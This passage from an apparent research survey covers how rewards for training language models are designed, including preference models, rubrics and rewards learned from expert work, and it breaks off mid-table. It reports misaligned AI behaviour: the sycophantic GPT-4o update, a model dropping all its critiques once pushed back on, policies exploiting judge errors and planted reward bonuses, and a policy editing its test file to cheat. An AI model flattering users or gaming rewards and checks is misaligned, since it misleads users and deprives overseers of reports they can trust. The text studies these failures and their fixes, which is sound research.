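OpenAI has described a case involving a different kind of quick approval. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made the model markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

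OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a ChatGPT update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, so the new reward may not be the whole explanation.

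Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI describes these testers as experienced model designers whose work involves "judgment and taste". But the automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Managers weighed these results against the testers' impression and decided to release the model. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

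The trial users couldn't serve as a check on the reward, because they liked the same thing that the buttons rewarded. The testers were looking for something else. Like the wine tasters in Hume's essay on taste, these few practised judges noticed a fault that a much larger group missed, but nobody could name it until after the release.

### Familiar text and the loss of variety

Raters may also favour answers that sound familiar. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), drawing on work by Zhang and colleagues, reports that people tend to prefer answers to which an untuned language model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Researchers call this typicality bias. A reward model that predicted raters' choices perfectly would reproduce the bias, so more data would not remove it.

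A small bias of this kind can have a large effect. Aouad and colleagues give the ideal result of training with a penalty for drift: the probability of an output $y$ becomes proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{b\,r(y)}$$

where $\pi_0(y)$ is its probability before training, $r(y)$ is its reward and $b$ is larger when the penalty is weaker. Now suppose the reward is quality plus a familiarity bonus, $a \log \pi_0(y)$. Among outputs of equal quality, the new probability is then proportional to $\pi_0(y)^{1+ab}$. Take three equally good ways to open a story, which the model used 60%, 30% and 10% of the time before training. If $ab$ is 2, training cubes these shares and rescales them, and they become about 89%, 11% and 0.4%. The third opening has almost vanished although nobody thought it was worse.

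Experiments have found this kind of narrowing. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports a study by Liu in which training on example answers preserved variety and training on preferences reduced it. After preference training, a model's answers to the same question all amounted to one answer for between 40% and 79% of the questions in a standard test. The undated note *Generative AI mode collapse* on gwern.net points out that this loss is easy to miss, because preference training often improves the typical answer and the sameness appears only across many answers. Its example is models that steer almost any poem towards rhyme.

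Typicality bias would lead raters to choose familiar writing, which appears to conflict with the eyeball kick, where they choose startling images. Both could be true of the same stories if the startling images come from a small stock that the model already tends to produce. But nobody seems to have measured how predictable R1's images were to an untuned model, so the two explanations remain separate guesses about its fiction.

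A model that writes in a narrow range may still recognise good work outside it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) compared models' writing with their choices as judges, and found that refining a model after its initial training made its writing more predictable but barely changed how much it favoured predictable writing by others. Simple prompting can also recover some variety. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called Verbalized Sampling. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five, each with an estimate of its probability, and picks one at random according to those estimates. The method's success suggests that training makes the model less likely to produce less common jokes but doesn't remove its ability to write them.

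### Screenwriters as raters

If quick, casual choices are the problem, developers could use better raters and have the reward model examine each story more closely. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) tried both at the Chinese company Alibaba in *Rewarding Creativity*. Professional screenwriters compared more than 4,000 pairs of stories but gave no reasons for their choices. The researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro analyse each pair and choose a winner, then do the same with the stories in reverse order. They kept about 1,400 analyses in which both choices matched the screenwriter's, and trained a reward model to imitate them. They then trained it further with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, adding pairs on which several leading models had agreed. The reward model received +1 when its verdict matched the pair's label and −1 when it didn't.

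On 500 new pairs of stories that screenwriters had judged, the reward model agreed with them 68.3% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size agreed 54.1% of the time, close to the average on WritingPreferenceBench. Claude 4 Sonnet, used as a judge, reached 62.0% and Gemini 60.0%. The reward model did better than both, even though they were among the models that helped label its training data, so it probably learned something from the screenwriters' choices that those models lacked.

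The researchers used the reward model to train a story-writing model with 72 billion parameters. The story-writing model wrote several stories for each prompt, and one was chosen at random as the reference. Each of the others received a reward of +1 if the reward model preferred it to the reference and −1 if not. Human annotators then compared the trained model's stories with Gemini's on 300 new prompts. They preferred the trained model's story 59.1% of the time and Gemini's 25.4% of the time, and the rest were ties.

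That comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the researchers had already trained their model on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text and on excerpts from published novels. A second comparison better isolates the effect of the reward. Li and colleagues trained another copy in the same way but with the Bradley–Terry reward model, and annotators preferred the story from the version trained with the reasoning reward in 62.7% of cases. Training with the reward model that agrees better with experts therefore did produce stories that people liked better. But the annotators judged one pair of stories at a time, so their judgements don't show whether the model writes much the same story for everyone.

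In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) trained a model to give feedback on stories, using three reward models fitted to people's ratings of 1,920 pieces of feedback. One predicted whether the feedback addressed the story's biggest problem, another whether it was specific to that story, and the third whether following it would improve the story. Specificity was much easier to predict (a correlation of 0.87 with people's ratings) than whether the feedback addressed the biggest problem (0.54). This is roughly what one would expect, since deciding which of a story's faults matters most takes more taste than noticing that a comment is generic. Human and model judges preferred the trained model's feedback to that of strong competitors, including Gemini 2.5 Flash.

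### Whether a model for everyone can have taste

An essay in The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, argues that AI will never develop good taste because taste mostly consists of rejecting things, and companies need their products to accommodate hundreds of millions of people. Tolstoy, for example, found Shakespeare repulsive, and Nabokov dismissed Dostoevsky, Faulkner and Hemingway. According to the essay, a product meant for everyone gives way whenever a user objects. The writer tested this by showing the essay to Claude Fable 5.2, which found five flaws and then withdrew all five when he argued back.

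This is partly right. In the example with the spare and ornate stories, a reward that pooled everyone's choices gave the highest score to a story that was nobody's favourite, and OpenAI's trial users liked the sycophantic model. But the problem in both cases is whose choices the developer collects and how it combines them. Li and colleagues used screenwriters and got a different reward, and other developers have learned rewards from published authors' own work. The essay concedes that AI is not incapable of discernment and that the obstacle is commercial, and one reader replied that the essay had in effect explained how to give AI taste.

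The essay may also overstate the commercial obstacle. OpenAI withdrew a model that users had liked in its tests, since flattery is not much use to someone who wants to know whether a business plan is any good. Companies can also sell specialised models, or let users choose a demanding editor over an agreeable assistant. Firmness is also not the same as taste. Hume asked for freedom from prejudice, and a critic who never yields to an argument may be prejudiced. If Fable's five objections were bad, it was right to drop them but wrong to raise them, whereas if some were good, it lacked firmness. The anecdote can't settle which, because nobody but the essay's author judged the objections.

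The essay's point about rejection exposes a gap in how reward models learn. The comparisons they are trained on show only that a rater rejected one answer in favour of another. A rater who finds both stories intolerable must still choose one, and the Bradley–Terry formula then treats that choice like any other. GRPO repeats the problem during training, because if the policy writes four bad stories, the least bad of them gets a positive advantage. The annotators for WritingPreferenceBench could mark both stories as bad, because they graded each story by itself before anyone formed pairs. A developer could train a reward model on such grades, but would also have to stop GRPO from reinforcing the best of a bad group, for instance by giving no positive advantage to any story below a minimum grade.

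## Rewards built from lists of criteria

A rater can prefer one answer to another without being able to say why. With a rubric, someone has to write the reasons down in advance as criteria. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $s_k$ is 1 when an answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Some criteria forbid something, and an answer meets them by avoiding it. The reward runs from 0 to 1 however long the list is. If the only criterion on the list is that the final answer is correct, the result is an ordinary verifiable reward.

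Suppose someone asks what to do about a twisted ankle, and the rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. Nine each give credit for a specific point, such as resting the ankle, raising it, or the signs that call for an X-ray. The tenth gives credit for making no false claims. A short, correct answer covers five of the nine points and meets the tenth criterion, so it scores 0.6. A long answer covers eight points but falsely says that anyone who can walk on an ankle can't have broken it, so it fails the tenth criterion but still scores 0.8. If the policy writes two answers of each kind, GRPO gives the long ones an advantage of +1 and the short ones −1.

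The developer could give the tenth criterion more weight. If its weight is $w$ and the others have weight 1, the short answer scores $(5+w)/(9+w)$ and the long one $8/(9+w)$, so the short answer wins only if $w$ is greater than 3. Against a long answer that covered all nine points, $w$ would have to be greater than 4. No weight helps if the judge misses the false claim, because both answers then get the credit. A better judge would fix that problem, but the developer would still have to balance the criteria well.

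### Medical answers and research plans

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, argued for this kind of reward. They had a language model write rubrics from reference answers for about 20,000 medical questions and as many science questions, with seven or eight criteria per rubric on average. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the version that worked best, the judge read the rubric and gave the answer one overall score from 1 to 10, which replaced the weighted sum.

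The rubric-trained model did better than a model trained on the same judge's scores without a rubric. The relative gains were up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. HealthBench also uses rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini marked the answers in both training and testing, so part of the larger gain may be skill at satisfying that judge. The GPQA-Diamond gain is better evidence of learning, because multiple-choice answers are either right or wrong.

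A further experiment, trained and tested on separate HealthBench questions, helps to explain where the benefit comes from.

| What the judge had when scoring | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8 |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9 |

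A reference answer alone and a rubric alone each added about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. So a rubric helps even when it contains no expert knowledge, probably because a weak judge grades more reliably with specific criteria to check.

The rubrics were uneven, though. One science question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and how "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of emulsifiers, would affect this. One criterion rewards explaining what immulcifiers do. The reference answer is a single sentence that correctly says boric acid dissolves better in ethanol. With the weights Gunjal and colleagues used for their weighted sum, that sentence would score only about 0.36 on the rubric the model wrote from it. A longer answer would be better, since the question asked for an explanation, but most of the rubric must have come from the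 model's own idea of a thorough answer.

Planning research is a harder test, since a plan can cover everything and still not be worth a year's work. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), a project led from Meta, used a language model to extract a research goal and a list of features that a good plan would need from each of 6,872 machine-learning papers. A second model cut each list to ten features. The researchers then trained a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba to write plans from the goals alone. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plans using the lists, which made grading a plan easier than writing one.

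A plan got credit for a criterion only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines. For example, it had to be specific, free of overlooked flaws, and economical with money and effort. In early experiments the plans grew much longer, so the researchers set a limit of 750 words and took a full point off any plan that exceeded it.

Twenty-five experts then compared the plans that the model wrote for 100 research goals before and after training. Three experts had 45 minutes each per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, and the average rating rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, because the experts had no part in the reward. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' view that the trained model's plans would lead to better results (73%) is a prediction.

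The training made the plans more complete but also more complicated. In their other answers, the experts thought the trained model's plan met the stated requirements better in 77% of comparisons and was the more thorough investigation in 73%. But they found it clearer in only 44% and more feasible in only 36%.

Economy was one of the seven guidelines, but the frozen copy marked it wrongly. It judged that the plans were becoming more economical during training, while a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged that they were becoming less so. After about step 120, the copy's overall scores kept rising but Claude's stopped keeping pace, and the later plans contained more superfluous detail. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100. They could do so because they had a stronger judge, which a company training the most capable model would not have.

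### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

Mahmoud and colleagues, whose experiment was cited earlier as an example of reward hacking, tried to separate the judge's errors from errors in the list of criteria. They also worked at Scale AI, and three of them had helped write *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model four times, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one in each of two subjects, medicine and science. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with their panel of three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both.

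These rates describe answers written before training, and training changes the answers. So every 25 steps the researchers measured what share of the judge's newly given credit all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The true shares of undeserved credit are probably higher, because credit counted as deserved if even one panel member approved it.

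A judge that grades ordinary answers correctly about 80% of the time can still be wrong about most of what a policy learns from it. As the policy runs out of easy ways to meet the criteria, a larger share of the reward it can still gain probably comes from the judge's mistakes.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 53,447 cases in which a judge gave undeserved credit by cause. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer satisfied only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out, such as the reason for a recommendation. In 29%, it accepted something close to what the criterion required, such as the right topic without the right claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the causes occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into single ones would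 presumably prevent some of these mistakes.

HealthBench provided an outside check on the medical models. The policy trained with the weak judge reached its highest score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge kept almost all its gain. The researchers repeated the weak-judge medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the share of undeserved credit rose by about 25 points at both sizes. They did not repeat the strong-judge runs with larger models.

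They also found a warning sign that can be checked without the panel. When the untrained model had the rubric in its prompt, the panel scored its medical answers at about 0.75. After training with the weak judge, the model never scored above 0.38 without the rubric. It could write answers that met the criteria when it was shown them, but it mostly failed to work out for itself what the answers should cover, a skill closer to judgement than to knowledge.

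The warning sign measures how far the policy has learned to write without the rubric what it would write with it. The policy writes ten answers to a question with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers calculate the probability the same policy gives those answers without the rubric. This probability rises as training succeeds. With the weak judge, the measure peaked at about the same time as the panel's score and then stalled or fell, while the judge's own score kept rising until the end of training. A developer could therefore have used the measure to tell roughly when to stop training.

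### What the list leaves out

A better judge can correct only the marking. Even after medical training with the strong judge, the verdict of Mahmoud and colleagues' three panel models depended on whether they used the rubric. With it, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. Without it, they preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7, without the rubric:

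| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include. The researchers had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 of the medical rubrics. Criteria for things to include, such as facts, disclaimers and headings, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria for things to avoid, such as errors and invented details, carried 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group. The twisted-ankle rubric has nearly the same split. During training, the share of include-criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoid-criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest rise, from 26% to 60%, was in safety disclaimers,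 which a model can add to almost any medical answer.

The answers also grew to nearly three times their original length. Answers that met more of the criteria for what to include made more claims, and more false ones, but the proportion of false claims was no higher. The policy seems to have made more errors mainly because it made more claims.

One rubric from the same collection, reprinted in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), shows how this happens. The question is at what age children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation common in toddlers. One sentence would be enough, since most cases occur between the ages of one and four. Two of the rubric's sixteen criteria require the answer to be brief and to keep to the age range. Others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and two technical names for the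 condition, each used at least twice. Few people with medical experience would answer a parent like that, but training with this rubric would reward a policy for doing so.

The evidence is limited because the policy in the main runs was small, each set-up had a single training run, and all the judges were models. The link between the 90-to-9 split and the decline in quality is also only a correlation, because nobody tested whether training a policy on rebalanced rubrics prevents the decline. Mahmoud and colleagues name that test as a next step.

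Even the judges who worked without the rubric had instructions to count false claims and to rate a short accurate answer above a longer one with several mistakes. This is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it favours the untrained model, and judges with no instructions might have preferred that model less than 78.4% of the time. The same trained model declined much less on HealthBench questions, where its overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. So the size of the decline depends on the questions and the standard, though both tests showed one.

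### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues looked for a fix that needs no new criteria. They trained Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 score the models' answers to new questions. With ordinary rubrics, Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. On science questions, Claude's scores fell 21.5 points from their peak. Gao and colleagues had found the same rise and fall with learned reward models.

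Their remedy is to remove a random part of each rubric at every training step. All the answers in a GRPO group are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the score only when that criterion is in use, while a generally better answer scores well whichever criteria remain.

The mathematics is simple if each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$. On average, every answer's lead over its group shrinks by the same factor, $1-f$, and GRPO's division by the spread of the scores roughly cancels this. What changes is the noise. If $\delta_k$ is the answer's mark on criterion $k$ minus the group's average mark, the variance of its lead is

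$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Suppose two answers are each 3 points ahead of their group, one because of a single criterion worth 3 points and the other because of three criteria worth 1 point each. When $f$ is one half, the variance is 2.25 for the first answer and 0.75 for the second. The policy therefore gets a less reliable signal from the answer that depends on one criterion. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that it explains their results.

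Dropping about half the criteria raised Claude's average score late in training by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. When 60% were dropped, the medical model performed slightly worse than with no dropout, probably because too little of the rubric remained to represent a good answer. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the answers in a group was worse still, which fits the idea that a reward concentrated on a few criteria is easier to exploit.

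Duplicate criteria weaken the method, because when two criteria are nearly the same and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. A variant that drops similar criteria together added another 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

But dropout slows the decline without stopping it. The science model still fell 16.4 points from its peak. The best scores with and without dropout were also close, at 31.5% and 31.2% in medicine and 69.8% and 67.5% in science, so a developer who knew when to stop training would gain little from dropout. Nearly all the comparisons rest on single training runs. Dropout also can't make up for criteria missing from the list, because it only selects at random from those already there.

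### New criteria, firmer checks and earlier warnings

Adding missing criteria during training deals with this last problem more directly. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that does this by having a language model compare pairs of answers and turn the differences into new criteria. If the policy starts to pad its answers, the language model can add a criterion against padding. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way did better than one trained on fixed, human-written rubrics and one trained on a judge's direct score. However, the test used only the original criteria, so it shows that the new criteria helped the policy satisfy the old ones, but not whether they caught faults the old ones had missed.

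*DR Tulu* (2025) applies the same idea to a model that searches for sources and writes long reports with citations. Its criteria change during training, drawing on the policy's attempts and on evidence from searches. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to get the criteria right before training. Most developers start with a question and ask a model what a good answer should contain, so the rubric includes only what that model suggests. *DEEPRUBRIC* starts with a topic, gathers documents on it, and divides the topic into smaller and smaller questions that the documents can answer. Only then does it write the main question and its rubric, both together.

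Their model matched or outperformed DR Tulu's model of the same size while using about a thirteenth of the computing time for reinforcement learning. A carefully built fixed list of criteria may therefore work as well as one that changes, although the two models were also trained on different questions. Neither approach helps much with questions that people really ask, because those don't come with a rubric designed for them.

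Another fix is to leave as little of the marking as possible to the judge model. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Huawei did this for questions about images. When a criterion calls for an exact value, such as a number or a time, a language model only copies the value from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model never sees the correct value, so it can't fill in that value when the answer omits it. A judge model marks the remaining criteria.

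In an audit with deliberately faulty answers, the program reduced false credit from 15.1% to 11.5% for answers that never reached a conclusion, and from 21.2% to 18.0% for answers designed to fool the judge. Compared with rewarding only the final answer, the whole method raised average scores on 15 tests by 0.8 to 1.7 points, depending on the training data. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes related work in which training with both mechanical checks for closed questions and rubrics for open ones did better than training with either alone.

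Yu and colleagues also give no reward to an answer that fails any essential criterion, however many others it meets. If the rule against false claims were essential in the twisted-ankle rubric, the long answer would score 0 and the short one would keep its 0.6. This solves the weighting problem, but it makes the judge's mistakes more serious, because one wrong mark on an essential criterion can now decide the whole reward. No program can yet check an arbitrary medical claim the way it can check a number. The method also still depends on rubrics written by other models, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

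Developers who can't prevent reward hacking might still notice it early. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built CHERRL, a test environment with a known weakness planted in the reward. An answer gets its normal rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 if it has an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or particular words. They tested four such features on two sets of tasks, and the policy, a model with 4 billion parameters, learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases. On HealthBench, ordinary rubric training raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

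The policy picked up some habits much sooner than others. It began to exploit the bonus for blessing phrases in medical answers after about 68 steps, and the one for self-praise after about 460. The early habits already tended to appear in good answers, so ordinary training had been making them more common anyway. Length and thoroughness probably belong in this group, which may be one reason rubric training so often leads to padding.

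Wang and colleagues then gave an AI agent the training logs, without telling it what they had planted. The agent compared early answers with late ones and estimated when the hacking had begun, with an average error of 20 steps over the six runs. Two simpler monitors, which looked at each step separately, missed three of the six. The agent proposes no remedy. The experiment also defines hacking as a gap between the reward and an ordinary rubric score, so it doesn't test whether the agent would notice a fault that the rubric missed.

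### Merits, faults and weights

It is easier to list what a good answer should include than the ways an answer could go wrong, because the question limits what is worth saying. A doctor could quickly write down most of the useful advice about a twisted ankle. To list the faults, the doctor would have to foresee that an answer might mislead by its emphasis, bury the one urgent point, sound too certain, or frighten someone with a minor injury. Gunjal and colleagues included criteria for likely mistakes in their rubrics, but the trained model scored 37.2% with or without them. They suggest that writing useful criteria for mistakes takes an expert's sense of where the model will go wrong, which the language model that wrote their rubrics may have lacked.

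A developer can instead forbid faults in general terms, with a criterion such as "contains nothing unnecessary". The seven guidelines in the research-plan study were of this kind. In a trial with a smaller model, training with both the guidelines and the specific criteria produced plans that met 29.7% of the criteria by Claude's marking, compared with 19.8% without the guidelines and 20.9% without the specific criteria. But the judge has to decide what is unnecessary, and the more faults a criterion covers, the more taste the judge needs to apply it. The frozen copy that marked those plans had a guideline about economy and misapplied it.

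A list of criteria also needs weights, because the criteria alone don't determine whether a more thorough answer is better than a clearer one. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests a method for inferring a rater's weights from a few of their choices, using data from 80 raters. Each choice rules out some sets of weights. If a rater's choices rule out every set, no weighted sum of those criteria can reproduce that rater's preferences.

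Ordinary preferences can produce this result. Suppose an editor likes detail in a well-organised essay but prefers less of it in a disorganised one. Detail would need a positive weight in the first case and a negative weight in the second. Adding a criterion for "detailed and well organised" would fix this case, but ten criteria make 45 possible pairs, and much of what an editor judges is how one quality affects another.

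Lists can still include particular decisions of taste, as the maintainers' criteria for printing a long warning did in Lu and colleagues' coding benchmark. Goel's experts rated 84% of the criteria extracted from papers as at least necessary for a good plan. A list can teach a policy to avoid plans that lack something necessary, but it gives the same score to all the plans that have everything necessary, even though some are much better than others.

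*Rubrics as Rewards* got its best results by letting the judge read the list and then score the answer as a whole. A good judge can then mark down an answer for an unlisted fault, or forgive a missing point that didn't matter. But this gives up some of the rubric's main advantage, which is that a developer can see exactly why an answer got its score.

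## Rewards learned from experts' own work

Experts have little time to rate answers or write criteria, and they can't always explain what they know. Their finished work records many of their decisions, including what to leave out. A developer can take a published story or an accepted bug fix as the standard, have the policy attempt the same task, and learn a reward from the differences. This method assumes that the expert's version is usually better and that the differences are related to quality.

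### Copying authors without a reward

The simplest way to use finished work is supervised fine-tuning, which needs no reward. It trains a model to predict each next word of the examples, much as in its first training but on a narrower set of texts. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human*, tested how well this works. They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors, such as Annie Ernaux and Salman Rushdie. The writers, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all received the same 20 sample excerpts, description of the author's style and detailed account of what the passage should contain.

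The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passages to be imitated. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers made 10,920 judgements comparing human and AI passages, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work.

| Readers and question | Odds ratio, prompted AI | Odds ratio, fine-tuned AI | Chance of choosing fine-tuned AI |
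|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, closeness to the author's style | 0.16 | 8.16 | 74% |
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 1.06 | 16.65 | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 5.42 | 70% |

An odds ratio above 1 means readers favoured the AI's passage. The ratios make this preference look stronger than it was, since 8.16 corresponds to choosing the AI's passage about three times in four.

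The trained writers' change of mind is the more informative result. They agreed with one another moderately well about quality, whereas the general readers agreed barely more than by chance. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analysed the reasons an earlier group of readers gave. General readers often praised a passage for being easy to follow, while the trained writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives and how particular images worked.

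Fine-tuning also removed many of the patterns that make AI writing recognizable. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the passages produced by prompting and only 3% of those produced after fine-tuning.

The study tested prose more than invention, because the instructions specified what should happen in each passage. It also included only one passage from each fine-tuned model. The human writers were imitators too, so the result doesn't show that a model can write as well as Ernaux.

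### Rewarding work that looks like an expert's

A known weakness of fine-tuning is that the model is trained on experts' sentences but later has to continue its own, so small errors can build up. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 25,000 popular stories from Reddit. The model's stories then lost to human stories more often than before, and they became incoherent and got stuck in loops.

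Reinforcement learning lets a model practise on its own attempts, but it needs a score. Damani and colleagues took theirs from a discriminator, a second model that estimates the probability that a person, and not the policy, produced an output. If people's work has some feature $z$ with probability $\rho(z)$ and the policy's has it with probability $\pi(z)$, the ideal discriminator gives

$$D(z)=\frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(z)+\pi(z)}$$

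Suppose 90% of programmers' bug fixes are small edits and 10% are complete rewrites, while the policy makes small edits 30% of the time and rewrites 70% of the time. A small edit scores 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75, and a rewrite scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.7), or 0.125, so training makes small edits more common. The discriminator keeps learning as the policy changes. Once the policy makes each kind of fix as often as the programmers do, both kinds score 0.5.

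This reward handles differences in taste better than a reward model fitted to pooled choices. Suppose half the expert stories are spare and half are ornate, but the policy writes spare ones 80% of the time. Spare stories then score about 0.38 and ornate ones about 0.71, so training favours the ornate style, which the policy uses less often than the experts do. A blend of the two that no expert writes would score 0, although it scored highest under the model fitted to pooled choices.

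Damani and colleagues multiplied the discriminator's score by a verifiable reward, so an output that failed the check scored zero, however human it looked. On bug fixing, this raised the share of correct fixes from 50% to 65%, about the same gain as training on tests alone. The edits stayed about as small as the programmers' own, whereas the model trained on tests alone tended to rewrite whole programs despite instructions not to.

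For stories, a judge model's preference replaced the tests, and the policy's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones. In a third task, an arithmetic puzzle, the policy could cheat by changing the file that tested its answer. It cheated more than 96% of the time with fine-tuning followed by an ordinary verifiable reward, but only 1% of the time with the discriminator, probably because once cheating became common, the discriminator could easily recognise it as the policy's work.

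In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) removed the verifiable reward. They used a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from what experts do. A single model alternates between two roles. As the policy, it writes an answer. As the critic, it compares that answer with an expert's and either tries to identify the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 when it is right, and the policy gets 1 when the critic is wrong. Both get a fraction of a point for a tie, because forcing a choice once the answers are equally good would only add noise.

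On mathematics problems, this method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 44.2% to 57.5%. Fine-tuning on the same expert answers lowered it to 42.3%, and training with a check for correct answers raised it to 66.2%. For poetry, GPT-5 judged the trained model's poem better than the expert's 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% after fine-tuning. The mathematics result is better evidence, since judge models have a poor record on creative writing. But the critic always compared the policy's solution with an expert's, so in mathematics it could use the expert's solution as an answer key, which isn't possible with a poem.

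### Turning the difference into criteria

A discriminator doesn't explain its score. In the Meta-led project *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead learn written criteria from the difference between experts' text and a model's. They call the method RL-XAR (reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics).

Their first experiment shows why ordinary judge models are unsuitable as a source of rewards. They removed a section, such as the introduction, from good computer-science papers and had two leading models write a replacement. Judge models preferred the replacement to the published section in between 63.5% and 84.6% of comparisons, depending on the writer and the judge. The replacement scored higher every time under rubrics that a model had written in the usual way. Training a model on either signal would have moved it away from the experts' writing.

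RL-XAR starts with instructions that a language model follows to write a rubric for any given paper. A judge model uses the rubrics to score the published sections and the policy's versions. Another model then examines the cases where the policy scored too well and revises the instructions to widen the gap in the expert's favour. The instructions have a maximum length, so the revising model can't keep adding requirements. After several revisions, the policy trains with GRPO on the resulting rubrics. The cycle then repeats with the improved policy, in principle until the published sections no longer score higher than the policy's.

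In a small trial, the revisions raised the experts' average score on five held-out papers from 3.4 to 5.0 and lowered the model's from 7.6 to 2.7. The original rubrics were checklists of each paper's claims and results, so they rewarded a section for summarising the whole paper. The revised ones rewarded selecting material, writing concisely and keeping to the section's purpose. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics were similarly biased towards including material. Comparison with experts' work corrected the bias in the section rubrics without an expert listing what a section should leave out.

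For the main experiment, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, on 2,244 sections, with a much larger Alibaba model as the judge. They trained it in two rounds and kept a third set of rubrics for testing. GPT-5.6 graded the test, and the scores are scaled so that the human originals get 10.

| Writer | Round 1 rubrics | Round 2 rubrics | Round 3 rubrics (test only) |
|---|---|---|---|
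| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
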